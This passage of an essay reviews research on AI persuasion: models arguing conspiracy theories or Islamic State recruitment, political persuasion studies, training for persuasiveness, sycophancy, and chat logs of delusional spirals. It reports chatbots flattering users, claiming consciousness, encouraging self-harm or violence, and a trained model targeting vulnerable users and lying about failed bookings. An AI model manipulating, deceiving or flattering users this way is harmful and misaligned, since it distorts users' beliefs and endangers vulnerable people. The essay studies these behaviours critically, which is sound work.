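Recruiters may not need specially built models. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to argue for 600 positions, from harmless opinions to terrorism, with another program playing the user. Many complied, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk the simulated user into joining the Islamic State. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in about 30 percent of cases on the most harmful topics. Google began working on the problem after the researchers reported it, and a later version of Gemini 2.5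 complied more than 50 percentage points less often. The test measured only whether the models would try, and nobody knows how often such an attempt would succeed with a real person.

### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory, and into one

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to change the person's mind. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered two months later. About a quarter of the participants no longer thought the theory was more likely true than not. Belief hardly changed in a control group that chatted about something else.

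Old conspiracy theories are easier to answer because critics have had decades to collect evidence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, repeated the test within days of the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 and 1,042 respectively, believed conspiracy theories about these events while little was yet known about them. The dialogues lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

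It is less certain that the dialogues made people warier of the next theory. After a second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first conversations, people who had talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of other participants of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But after a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks after Kirk's death, participants who had discussed Kirk with the model were no less suspicious than the others.

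The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved, in points out of 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
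|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Standard GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference, but a simple instruction to be accurate reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds. It kept some of that ability because a model can mislead with carefully selected true facts.

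People rated the model that argued for the theory as more collaborative and said it gave them more new information. However, they were much less willing to share the theory. Arguments against a theory sharply reduced the share of people who would post in its favor, while arguments for it had little effect on posting.

The experiment could not show how long the increase in belief would have lasted, because the researchers corrected every false claim immediately afterward. The correction reduced participants' belief to below its starting level. Outside a laboratory, someone would first have to know that a correction was needed.

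### How deep it goes

Software already selects much of what people see, and a chatbot could also do the work of QAnon's "bakers", the followers who pieced clues together, by finding a hidden link between any two facts a user brings it. If the Gavalas family is right, a chatbot has done this without a crowd. People may be less convinced when a chatbot solves the puzzle, since part of QAnon's appeal was solving it oneself.

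Tailoring the argument to the person seems to help. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, reading a list of the known facts instead of having a dialogue lowered belief by only about 1 point more than an unrelated chat did. But the dialogues were also longer and let people answer back, so tailoring may not explain the whole difference. Such dialogues can reach millions of people at little cost and without confining anyone.

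Most of the changes are small or narrow, though. A feed moved opinions on current issues by a few points without changing anyone's party, and the dialogues changed how likely people thought a particular story was to be true. Believing a story can change how people vote or whom they trust, but it doesn't necessarily reorganize their lives. PRRI's 14 percent would be more than 30 million adults, but by late 2021 researchers at the University of Maryland had counted about a hundred QAnon followers who had committed crimes linked to their beliefs, more than half of them in the attack on the US Capitol.

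In November 2021, hundreds of people gathered in Dallas, where President Kennedy had died, expecting to see his dead son return. Many had come because of Michael Protzman, who had built a following online by claiming to find messages in numbers. Several dozen stayed with him for months. Relatives told reporters that some had cut off their families and given the group their savings. These followers had found the belief on their own, but they gave up their old lives only after they had a leader and were living with other believers.

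## Persuasion by AI in single conversations

The dialogues about conspiracy theories showed that a few minutes with a language model can change how strongly people believe a story. Similar experiments have tested whether models can also change political opinions and moral judgments. In the best of them, researchers randomly choose who talks to a persuading model and question people again weeks or months later. This lets them check whether the conversation caused a change and whether the change outlasted it, which Lifton and Schein could not do for thought reform.

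### Nine minutes on a policy question

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. They could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

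On average across all the versions tested, a conversation moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what made the models more convincing.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 | 6.1 |
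| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (estimate) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The extra training that worked used a second model, called a reward model. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing.

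Instructing the model to supply facts made it more persuasive than seven other approaches did. Appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which a persuader asks about the listener's own experiences, were among those that did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the eight approaches, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

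Personalization added the least to persuasion, although many people fear it most. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. None of this added more than 1 point. In a 2025 experiment with 900 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it had a few personal facts about the listener, but not reliably so without them. Their study was far smaller, so its estimate is much less precise.

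The 0.4 points measure the gain from giving the model a short profile of the person. Any conversation is already partly tailored, because the model responds to what the person says, and this probably explains some of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message. The experiments didn't give a model anything like the life story that a Chinese study group worked from, or a year of someone's private messages. A persuader with that much material might gain more.

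### More claims, more of them false

An automated fact-checker that agreed closely with professionals rated 81 percent of the models' 466,769 claims accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1. About 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

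The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run out of facts they know when they have to produce twenty in a few minutes. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less convincing. True arguments are much easier to find for most policies than for a conspiracy that never happened.

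### Debate champions and canvassers

None of this showed whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, first posted in June 2026. Participants discussed British policy questions by text with either a person or a model, without knowing which. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

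| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted the listener and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

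The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to a debater's pace and length, it made an average of 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and no longer did better than the coached debaters. So its advantage came mostly from how much it could say. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

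Some of the rules made the contest easier for the AI. People could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and everyone was talking to a stranger. A friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive than a debater, and so might anyone speaking face to face.

The researchers also measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6, and each participant could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is much less certain than the AI's lead, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

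### How much of the change lasts

When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues questioned participants again one month after the first of their experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Among the 2,782 participants in the 2026 study whom Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and those who had talked to the AI donated no detectably larger share of it than the others.

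The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that survived, but the other 11 could have been real changes that faded or ratings given partly to be agreeable, and we can't tell which from the follow-up. Either way, people internalized little of what they seemed to accept on the day.

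### From opinions to moral judgments

Opinions on policy are easier to change than values, because most people have thought little about most policies. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgments, which are closer to values. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating four of the scenarios, each participant discussed them for five minutes apiece with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After rating the other four, participants chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated all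 the scenarios again about two weeks later.

| Average rating | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but ratings tend to move that way by themselves, an effect called regression to the mean. A participant who gives the manager an 8 in a severe mood may usually give a 7, so his next rating will probably be lower whatever anyone says to him. The steady ratings in the bottom row don't rule this out, because that row averages high ratings, which would drift down, with low ones, which would drift up. Teng and colleagues' overall persuasion score has a similar flaw, because it counted any move toward the middle as a success for the persuading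 chatbot, while rises and falls cancelled out after neutral chats.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by separating the neutral-chat scenarios that people had rated above 5 from those they had rated below 5. Right after the chats, ratings had changed significantly only for scenarios the chatbot had argued about, so regression does not explain the immediate change. But two weeks later, high ratings had also fallen significantly for scenarios the chatbot had not argued about.

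The researchers note that the ratings the AI had persuaded people to lower held steady over those two weeks, and conclude that its effect lasted. A better test, which they don't report, would compare how far these ratings fell from the first measurement to the last with how far neutral-chat ratings that had started equally high fell. They also write that the effect grew stronger with time, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant.

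Neutral chats are also a weak control because nobody discussed the scenario in them. Five minutes of thinking about a manager's motives might soften a harsh judgment even if the chatbot took no side. If the researchers had randomly chosen which side the chatbot argued, they could have separated its influence from both regression and reflection. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl did roughly this in 2023 with 767 Americans, who read advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants' judgments tended to follow the advice they had read, although most thought they would have judged the same way without it. This makes it more plausible that a chatbot can sway a moral judgment on the spot, but Krügel and his colleagues did not measure whether the influence lasted.

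A changed rating of one scenario also does not show that a person's values have changed, since they can decide that the manager had an excuse and still care as much about fairness as before. Participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved changed little and inconsistently. The evidence for lasting change in values is therefore much weaker than the paper's title implies.

### Rational and manipulative persuasion

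Philosophers usually distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Someone who persuades rationally offers reasons that bear on the question and leaves the listener able to weigh them, as a doctor does when explaining the risks of an operation. A manipulator gets around the listener's judgment, for instance by deceiving him, rushing him or making him feel guilty. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is also hidden, and tends to stop working when the target notices it. A companion app that begs a user not to log off is manipulating him, though fairly openly.

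The political experiments fall somewhere in between. The models offered facts and arguments, and participants felt they had learned from them. But 37 claims in about 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which left participants no time to check them. In the 2026 study, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. Giving reasons is supposed to be a better way of changing minds than pressure because good reasons should convince people more than bad ones, but in these conversations they mostly didn't.

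Teng's chatbot raised points that a thoughtful friend might raise, such as the person's motives and whether the harm could be undone. But its instructions described it as neutral and told it never to reveal which way it was steering. It would have argued the opposite to someone who had started at the other end of the scale. Participants found it about as likable and convincing as the neutral chatbot. Teng and colleagues took this as a sign that no participants noticed the steering, but they don't report asking them whether they had.

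Noticing might not have protected people anyway. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

### Why it is easier to train a model to convince than to be right

According to the essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, a developer who wants a convincing model only has to ask paid raters whether an answer convinced them, but a developer who wants a model that explains things correctly needs experts to check the answers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that this difference in difficulty is greatest in philosophy, where raters can still say whether an argument persuaded them but people don't agree on what makes an answer correct.

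The reward model in the 2025 experiments learned from opinion changes that the researchers had already measured, and its training included no information about whether claims were true. On the open models, the method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2. The researchers could detect this loss because a fact-checker can look up a claim about hospital waiting times, but no fact-checker could have told Teng's participants how wrong it is to promote a cousin. A developer who trained a model on users' approval of its moral advice could make the advice steadily more convincing without ever finding out whether it was getting better or worse. For this reason, Dai considers progress on what counts as a correct philosophical answer crucial to defending people against AI persuasion.

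Philosophers can still spot contradictions and hidden assumptions, and a rater who has a week to think and a critic to consult gives a more useful signal than one who has just finished reading. Human movements also have this problem, since a sect keeps the teachings that retain members whether or not they are true. But a sect may need years to find out which teachings do this, while the reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations collected within months.

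The measured gains from such training are modest so far, especially the 0.6 points on commercial models. Dai's argument is a reason to expect developers to get better at making models convincing than at making them right about morality. It is not yet known how much more convincing models can become.

### Attention, rating scales and rival voices

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend ten minutes arguing about policy with a machine trying to change their minds. Outside a survey, a persuader would first have to get people to start the conversation, and the experiments did not measure how hard that is.

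Most of the results are ratings on a scale, and people can move a slider without committing to anything. Many people's ratings did cross the midpoint. Of those who had opposed a policy at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people. The donations were real money, but they came from a pound that the researchers had just given the participants. None of these studies measured actions such as changing a vote, leaving a church or giving away savings, which would be much stronger evidence.

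There was also nobody arguing the other side in these conversations. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters toward her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, models moved people by about 10 points. One likely reason for the smaller effect in the US is that Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates from all sides, though the countries differ in other ways too.

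In Hackenburg's studies, only the participants responded to the model, and they usually knew far less about the subject than it did. Many probably heard the other side only later, from a friend or the news, which may be one reason most of the change in their views had disappeared within ten months.

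## Months of conversation with a chatbot

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told a model which position to argue for, and each conversation lasted a few minutes. Outside the laboratory, most people talk to chatbots that nobody has told to persuade them, and some come back every day for months. A few have come to believe that they are prophets, that they have overturned physics, or that their chatbot is a conscious being in danger, though no cult or government was trying to convince them of it.

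### From user approval to flattery

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Developers then train it to give answers that people like. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which they will choose, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Developers can also get free feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply.

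Both methods reward the answers people approve of at the moment they read them. People like hearing that they are right, so answers that agree with them score a little higher. Over many rounds of training, this makes the chatbot sycophantic.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Myra Cheng and others on this tendency. Sycophantic chatbots validated users almost 50 percent more than people judging the same situations did. Users trusted these chatbots more and rated them higher. Users also became surer that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel.

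In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*, a blog post quoting press coverage, describes how easily a user got the model to validate the statement "Today I realized I am a prophet." OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and later explained that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

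### How an idea comes back stronger

When a user mentions a half-formed idea, a chatbot may restate it more clearly, add reasons and call it important. The user may take this as a second opinion and start his next message from the stronger version, which the chatbot improves again. In one exchange, a user wondered whether an AI that could not feel stillness could be sentient, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Michigan Public (2026) reports that members of a support group for people who have been through such episodes describe hours of rambling conversation in which the chatbot kept affirming them.

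Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he has made a mathematical discovery, and assumes that an informed listener would be twice as likely to agree with him if he were right. If he treats each time a chatbot agrees as independent evidence, his odds double each time, rising from 1 to 9 at the start to 32 to 9, or 78 percent, after five agreements. This would be sound reasoning if five mathematicians had checked his work separately. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still be at 10 percent.

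Knowing about sycophancy may not be enough to protect a user from it. In 2026 Kartik Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, in which even a perfectly rational user could spiral into a false belief. This could happen even when the chatbot made only true statements and the user knew that it might be flattering him, because the chatbot could choose which truths to mention and the user could not tell exactly how much to discount them. The model shows that such a spiral is possible, but not how often real people fall into one.

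### Targeting the few who reward it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that repeatedly trained small open models on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. Some of these users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them, which it soon learned to do. Even when only 2 percent of the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from background details and gave everyone else ordinary advice.

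Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to prevent it, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but sometimes it only made the manipulation subtler. For example, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking.

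This work is now dated. The models were far weaker than today's, and the researchers had written the simulated users to reward bad advice. Nobody seems to have shown that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable people in this way. Later research has found that users in real conversations do tend to approve of replies that may mislead them.

### Sharma and colleagues: 1.5 million real conversations

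Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that his beliefs about reality are inaccurate, his value judgments are not authentically his own, or his actions do not fit his values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead him into thinking the land is degraded scrub, pressure him into putting the economy first when he cares more about the forest, or write a public comment for him that does not express his view.

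A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. They rated it severe if, for example, the user systematically handed over his moral judgment to the chatbot. The sample covered one week in December 2025.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
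| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against his own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user's value judgments had been distorted | None found |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

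When users' beliefs were at risk of distortion, the chatbot usually validated their own ideas and seldom made things up. Users sought confirmation, received it and built on it, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew. Some users took ordinary coincidences as signs of surveillance, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The distortion was more stable in conversations about right and wrong, where users repeatedly asked who was to blame in a quarrel and generally accepted the chatbot's verdict that a partner was "toxic" or "manipulative".

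The table shows no distorted value judgments, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. The researchers looked at one conversation at a time and could detect a change in values only if the user mentioned it. Someone who gradually took on a chatbot's view of marriage over six months would probably never say so. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomized trials of sustained chatbot use, but these tested for psychological benefits, not changes in values.

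The researchers then studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users' own actions or value judgments had gone wrong, probably because many of these users had noticed and expressed regret. So a developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward distortions that users did not notice.

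Anthropic's preference model did not simply reproduce this bias. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Among the conversations that users rated, those with the potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because of newer models, different users or a change in who left ratings.

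### Nineteen people's chat logs

Researchers can study rare cases more easily by starting with people who say they were harmed. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 such people. About four fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label the logs. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78 percent of a sample of 560 labels, so percentages based on its labels are approximate.

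More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (one passage in the paper gives a figure above 80). In 37.5 percent of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. About 15 percent of the users' own messages showed delusional thinking. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, similarly came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics.

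Chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21 percent of their messages, and every user came to treat a chatbot as sentient. One user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. This doesn't prove that the romance kept people talking, because someone enjoying a conversation is likely both to say something affectionate and to stay.

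The researchers checked by hand the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10 percent. When users talked about violence against others, chatbots encouraged them in 17 or 33 percent of cases (the paper gives both figures). One man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. His chatbot suggested that he resurrect her first and then take revenge with her at his side. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

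The study can't show how common such spirals are because the researchers chose people who reported harm. It also had no logs from similar people who weren't harmed, whom GPT-4o may have flattered just as often.

### Spiralism

Most accounts of chatbot delusions describe people who withdrew from friends and family. *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots*, a Rolling Stone article, describes others who found one another on Reddit and Discord and began spreading their beliefs together. The software engineer Adele Lopez had named the phenomenon in September 2025, in her post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong. She looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were doing with people who supposedly had "LLM-induced psychosis", and decided that was the wrong category.

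She found chatbot personas with very similar preoccupations, above all spirals. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* lists other recurring words, including "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice". The personas encouraged users to help "awaken" more personas, and users posted texts that could bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot.

According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, The Verge traced most of this to long, personal exchanges in which users asked chatbots about their identity or consciousness. The conversations then drifted toward mysticism, AI rights and requests to spread the message. CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI, found that most of the cases it examined began with GPT-4o, and that users then carried the personas over to other companies' chatbots. About 30 percent of the personas it tracked went on to organize something, such as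 a community or a manifesto.

Spiralism has a very small following. One uncertain estimate is about 10,000 cases across several platforms at one point in 2025. ChatGPT alone had around 800 million weekly users that autumn, so even if every case had been a different ChatGPT user, they would have made up about one user in 80,000.

Lopez's impression from strangers' posts was that psychosis was the exception, that many cases were harmless and that most of the personas were "parasitic", meaning that they harmed their users. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. A persona can spread without wanting anything, because a text that persuades people to pass it on, like a chain letter, will end up in more conversations than one that doesn't.

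### Lifton's criteria, one at a time

Lifton drew up his eight criteria of totalism for environments that people had deliberately built. The criteria only partly fit the chat logs and spiralism.

- Milieu control is mostly missing. A chatbot cannot stop anyone from phoning a friend, though some users shut other people out themselves. Among Claude conversations with moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter involved users whose other support had collapsed.
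- Mystical manipulation appears without a manipulator. Chatbots told users that they had a special mission, and one announced, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." Users took this for a revelation, though nobody had staged it.
- The demand for purity is missing. Study groups told members that they were full of faults, while these chatbots told users that they were exceptional.
- The cult of confession appears only in part. Users disclose a great deal, but they don't have to accuse themselves, and nobody uses their admissions to shame them.
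- Sacred science appears in the pseudoscientific theories, especially when the chatbot explains away evidence against them.
- Loading the language appears in spiralism, which has its own vocabulary. Whether words like "recursion" cut off doubt, as "bourgeois mentality" did, is unknown.
- Doctrine over person is nearly reversed. Western prisoners had to fit their lives to the Party's version of history, but a chatbot builds the doctrine out of the user's own ideas.
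- The dispensing of existence is missing for the user, whom nobody threatens. Some users did come to see AI developers as murderers.

Chinese cadres and sect leaders also knew what they wanted people to believe. Chatbot companies have an interest in how long users stay, but not in whether they become spiralists. Nobody punishes a spiralist who loses interest, and he can leave by closing the chat window, although some companion apps send pleading messages to users who say goodbye. He may stay because he is fond of the chatbot and would lose an identity that nobody else recognizes.

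A chatbot user also has less reason to resist than a member of a study group did, because the ideas seem to be his own and he gets praise for them.

### Illness, base rates and the name "AI psychosis"

Some of these people may have been ill before the chatbot influenced them. A person entering a manic episode sleeps little and talks a lot, so chatting all night may be a symptom rather than a cause. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, note that features of mania are common in the reported cases. They also note that some of the users had no recorded history of severe mental illness, and that many were older than people usually are when a psychotic disorder first appears. This is some evidence that the chatbot contributed, but people have no history of an illness before their first episode, and journalists may prefer to report cases in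 which nothing had seemed wrong before.

Nobody knows how many such cases would have occurred anyway. Around 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, more than 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would develop one in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on them, and many would mention their delusions to it. A study comparing heavy users with similar people who don't use chatbots would help, but none seems to exist. Psychiatrists' case notes are slightly better evidence than press reports. One large review of them, cited by Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients whom a chatbot might have harmed.

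In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) consider the term a mistake. They criticize one proposed definition for covering any psychiatric symptom that worsens after heavy chatbot use, even the worry and insomnia of an anxious person who has not lost touch with reality. They also argue that the delusions are new only in their content. People believed that they were messiahs, or that someone was secretly in love with them, long before chatbots. Classifying patients by the content of their delusions could also mislead doctors. For example, the belief that neighbors are spying can occur in both schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment.

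This is a good argument against a new diagnosis, but it doesn't settle whether chatbots cause delusions, because a new cause can produce a known disorder. Nielsen and Osler themselves think something about these relationships is new, and call it "existential drift". Someone who withdraws into a private world usually loses the sense of sharing it with others, but with a chatbot that agrees with him, he can keep that sense.

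Pollak and colleagues regard the clinical cases as the visible extreme of a wider shift in how people decide what is real and whom to trust. If they are right, milder changes in many people may matter more for values than the delusions do. This is still a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because public debate about AI could also unsettle people who have never used a chatbot.

### What the companies changed

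OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would direct users in crisis to outside help, and that staff would review conversations in which a user seemed likely to hurt someone. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 later that year, while facing lawsuits from parents. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored the older model for paying customers when many users protested, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

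The clearest published measurement comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o when clinicians compared their responses in difficult conversations involving psychosis or mania. OpenAI decided what counted as undesirable, and the test assessed the models' answers, not their effects on users. About 12 percent of the chats in Moore and colleagues' logs were with GPT-5. These still contained flattery and delusions, but there were too few of them to tell whether GPT-5 was any better.

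## How much labor indoctrination takes

The persuasion techniques that changed people most took a great deal of human labor, which is expensive. Cellmates in Peking worked on one prisoner day and night, and members of the Unification Church never left a guest alone. A chatbot can talk to someone every day for months at very little cost. If the need for labor kept intensive persuasion rare, chatbots could make it common.

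### A persuader for every dozen people

Schein repeats a Chinese claim, taken from A. Doak Barnett, that 15 percent of the population could propagandize the other 85 percent. The 1953 census counted about 580 million people, so 15 percent would have been about 87 million, more than ten times the Party's membership. If the claim was true, most of these propagandists were ordinary people helping for a few weeks. A single cadre usually led each study group of about a dozen and reported on its progress, while the other members did most of the arguing without pay.

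Schein thought the results depended partly on how skilled the cadres were, and skilled cadres took years to produce. In the 1930s and 1940s, Communist guerrilla units were so scattered that even ordinary soldiers had to learn the doctrine well enough to persuade others.

The authorities in Xinjiang have used similar numbers of people more recently. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that the authorities had sent more than a million officials to spend a week in people's homes in December 2017. The region had roughly 13 million Uyghurs and Kazakhs, or about 13 for each official. Most of these officials had other jobs.

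Propagandists can reach more people online. China's paid commentators are known as the "50 cent army", after the fee they supposedly earn per post. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that these commentators wrote about 448 million posts a year, or one for every three people in China. Most were government employees, and they usually changed the subject instead of arguing. Censorship takes labor too. In 2018 the news app Toutiao, under pressure from regulators, promised to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

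### The cost of a lasting convert

The cost of persuading someone for good depends on four quantities:

cost per lasting convert = (hours per person × hourly cost) ÷ (share who change × share who stay changed)

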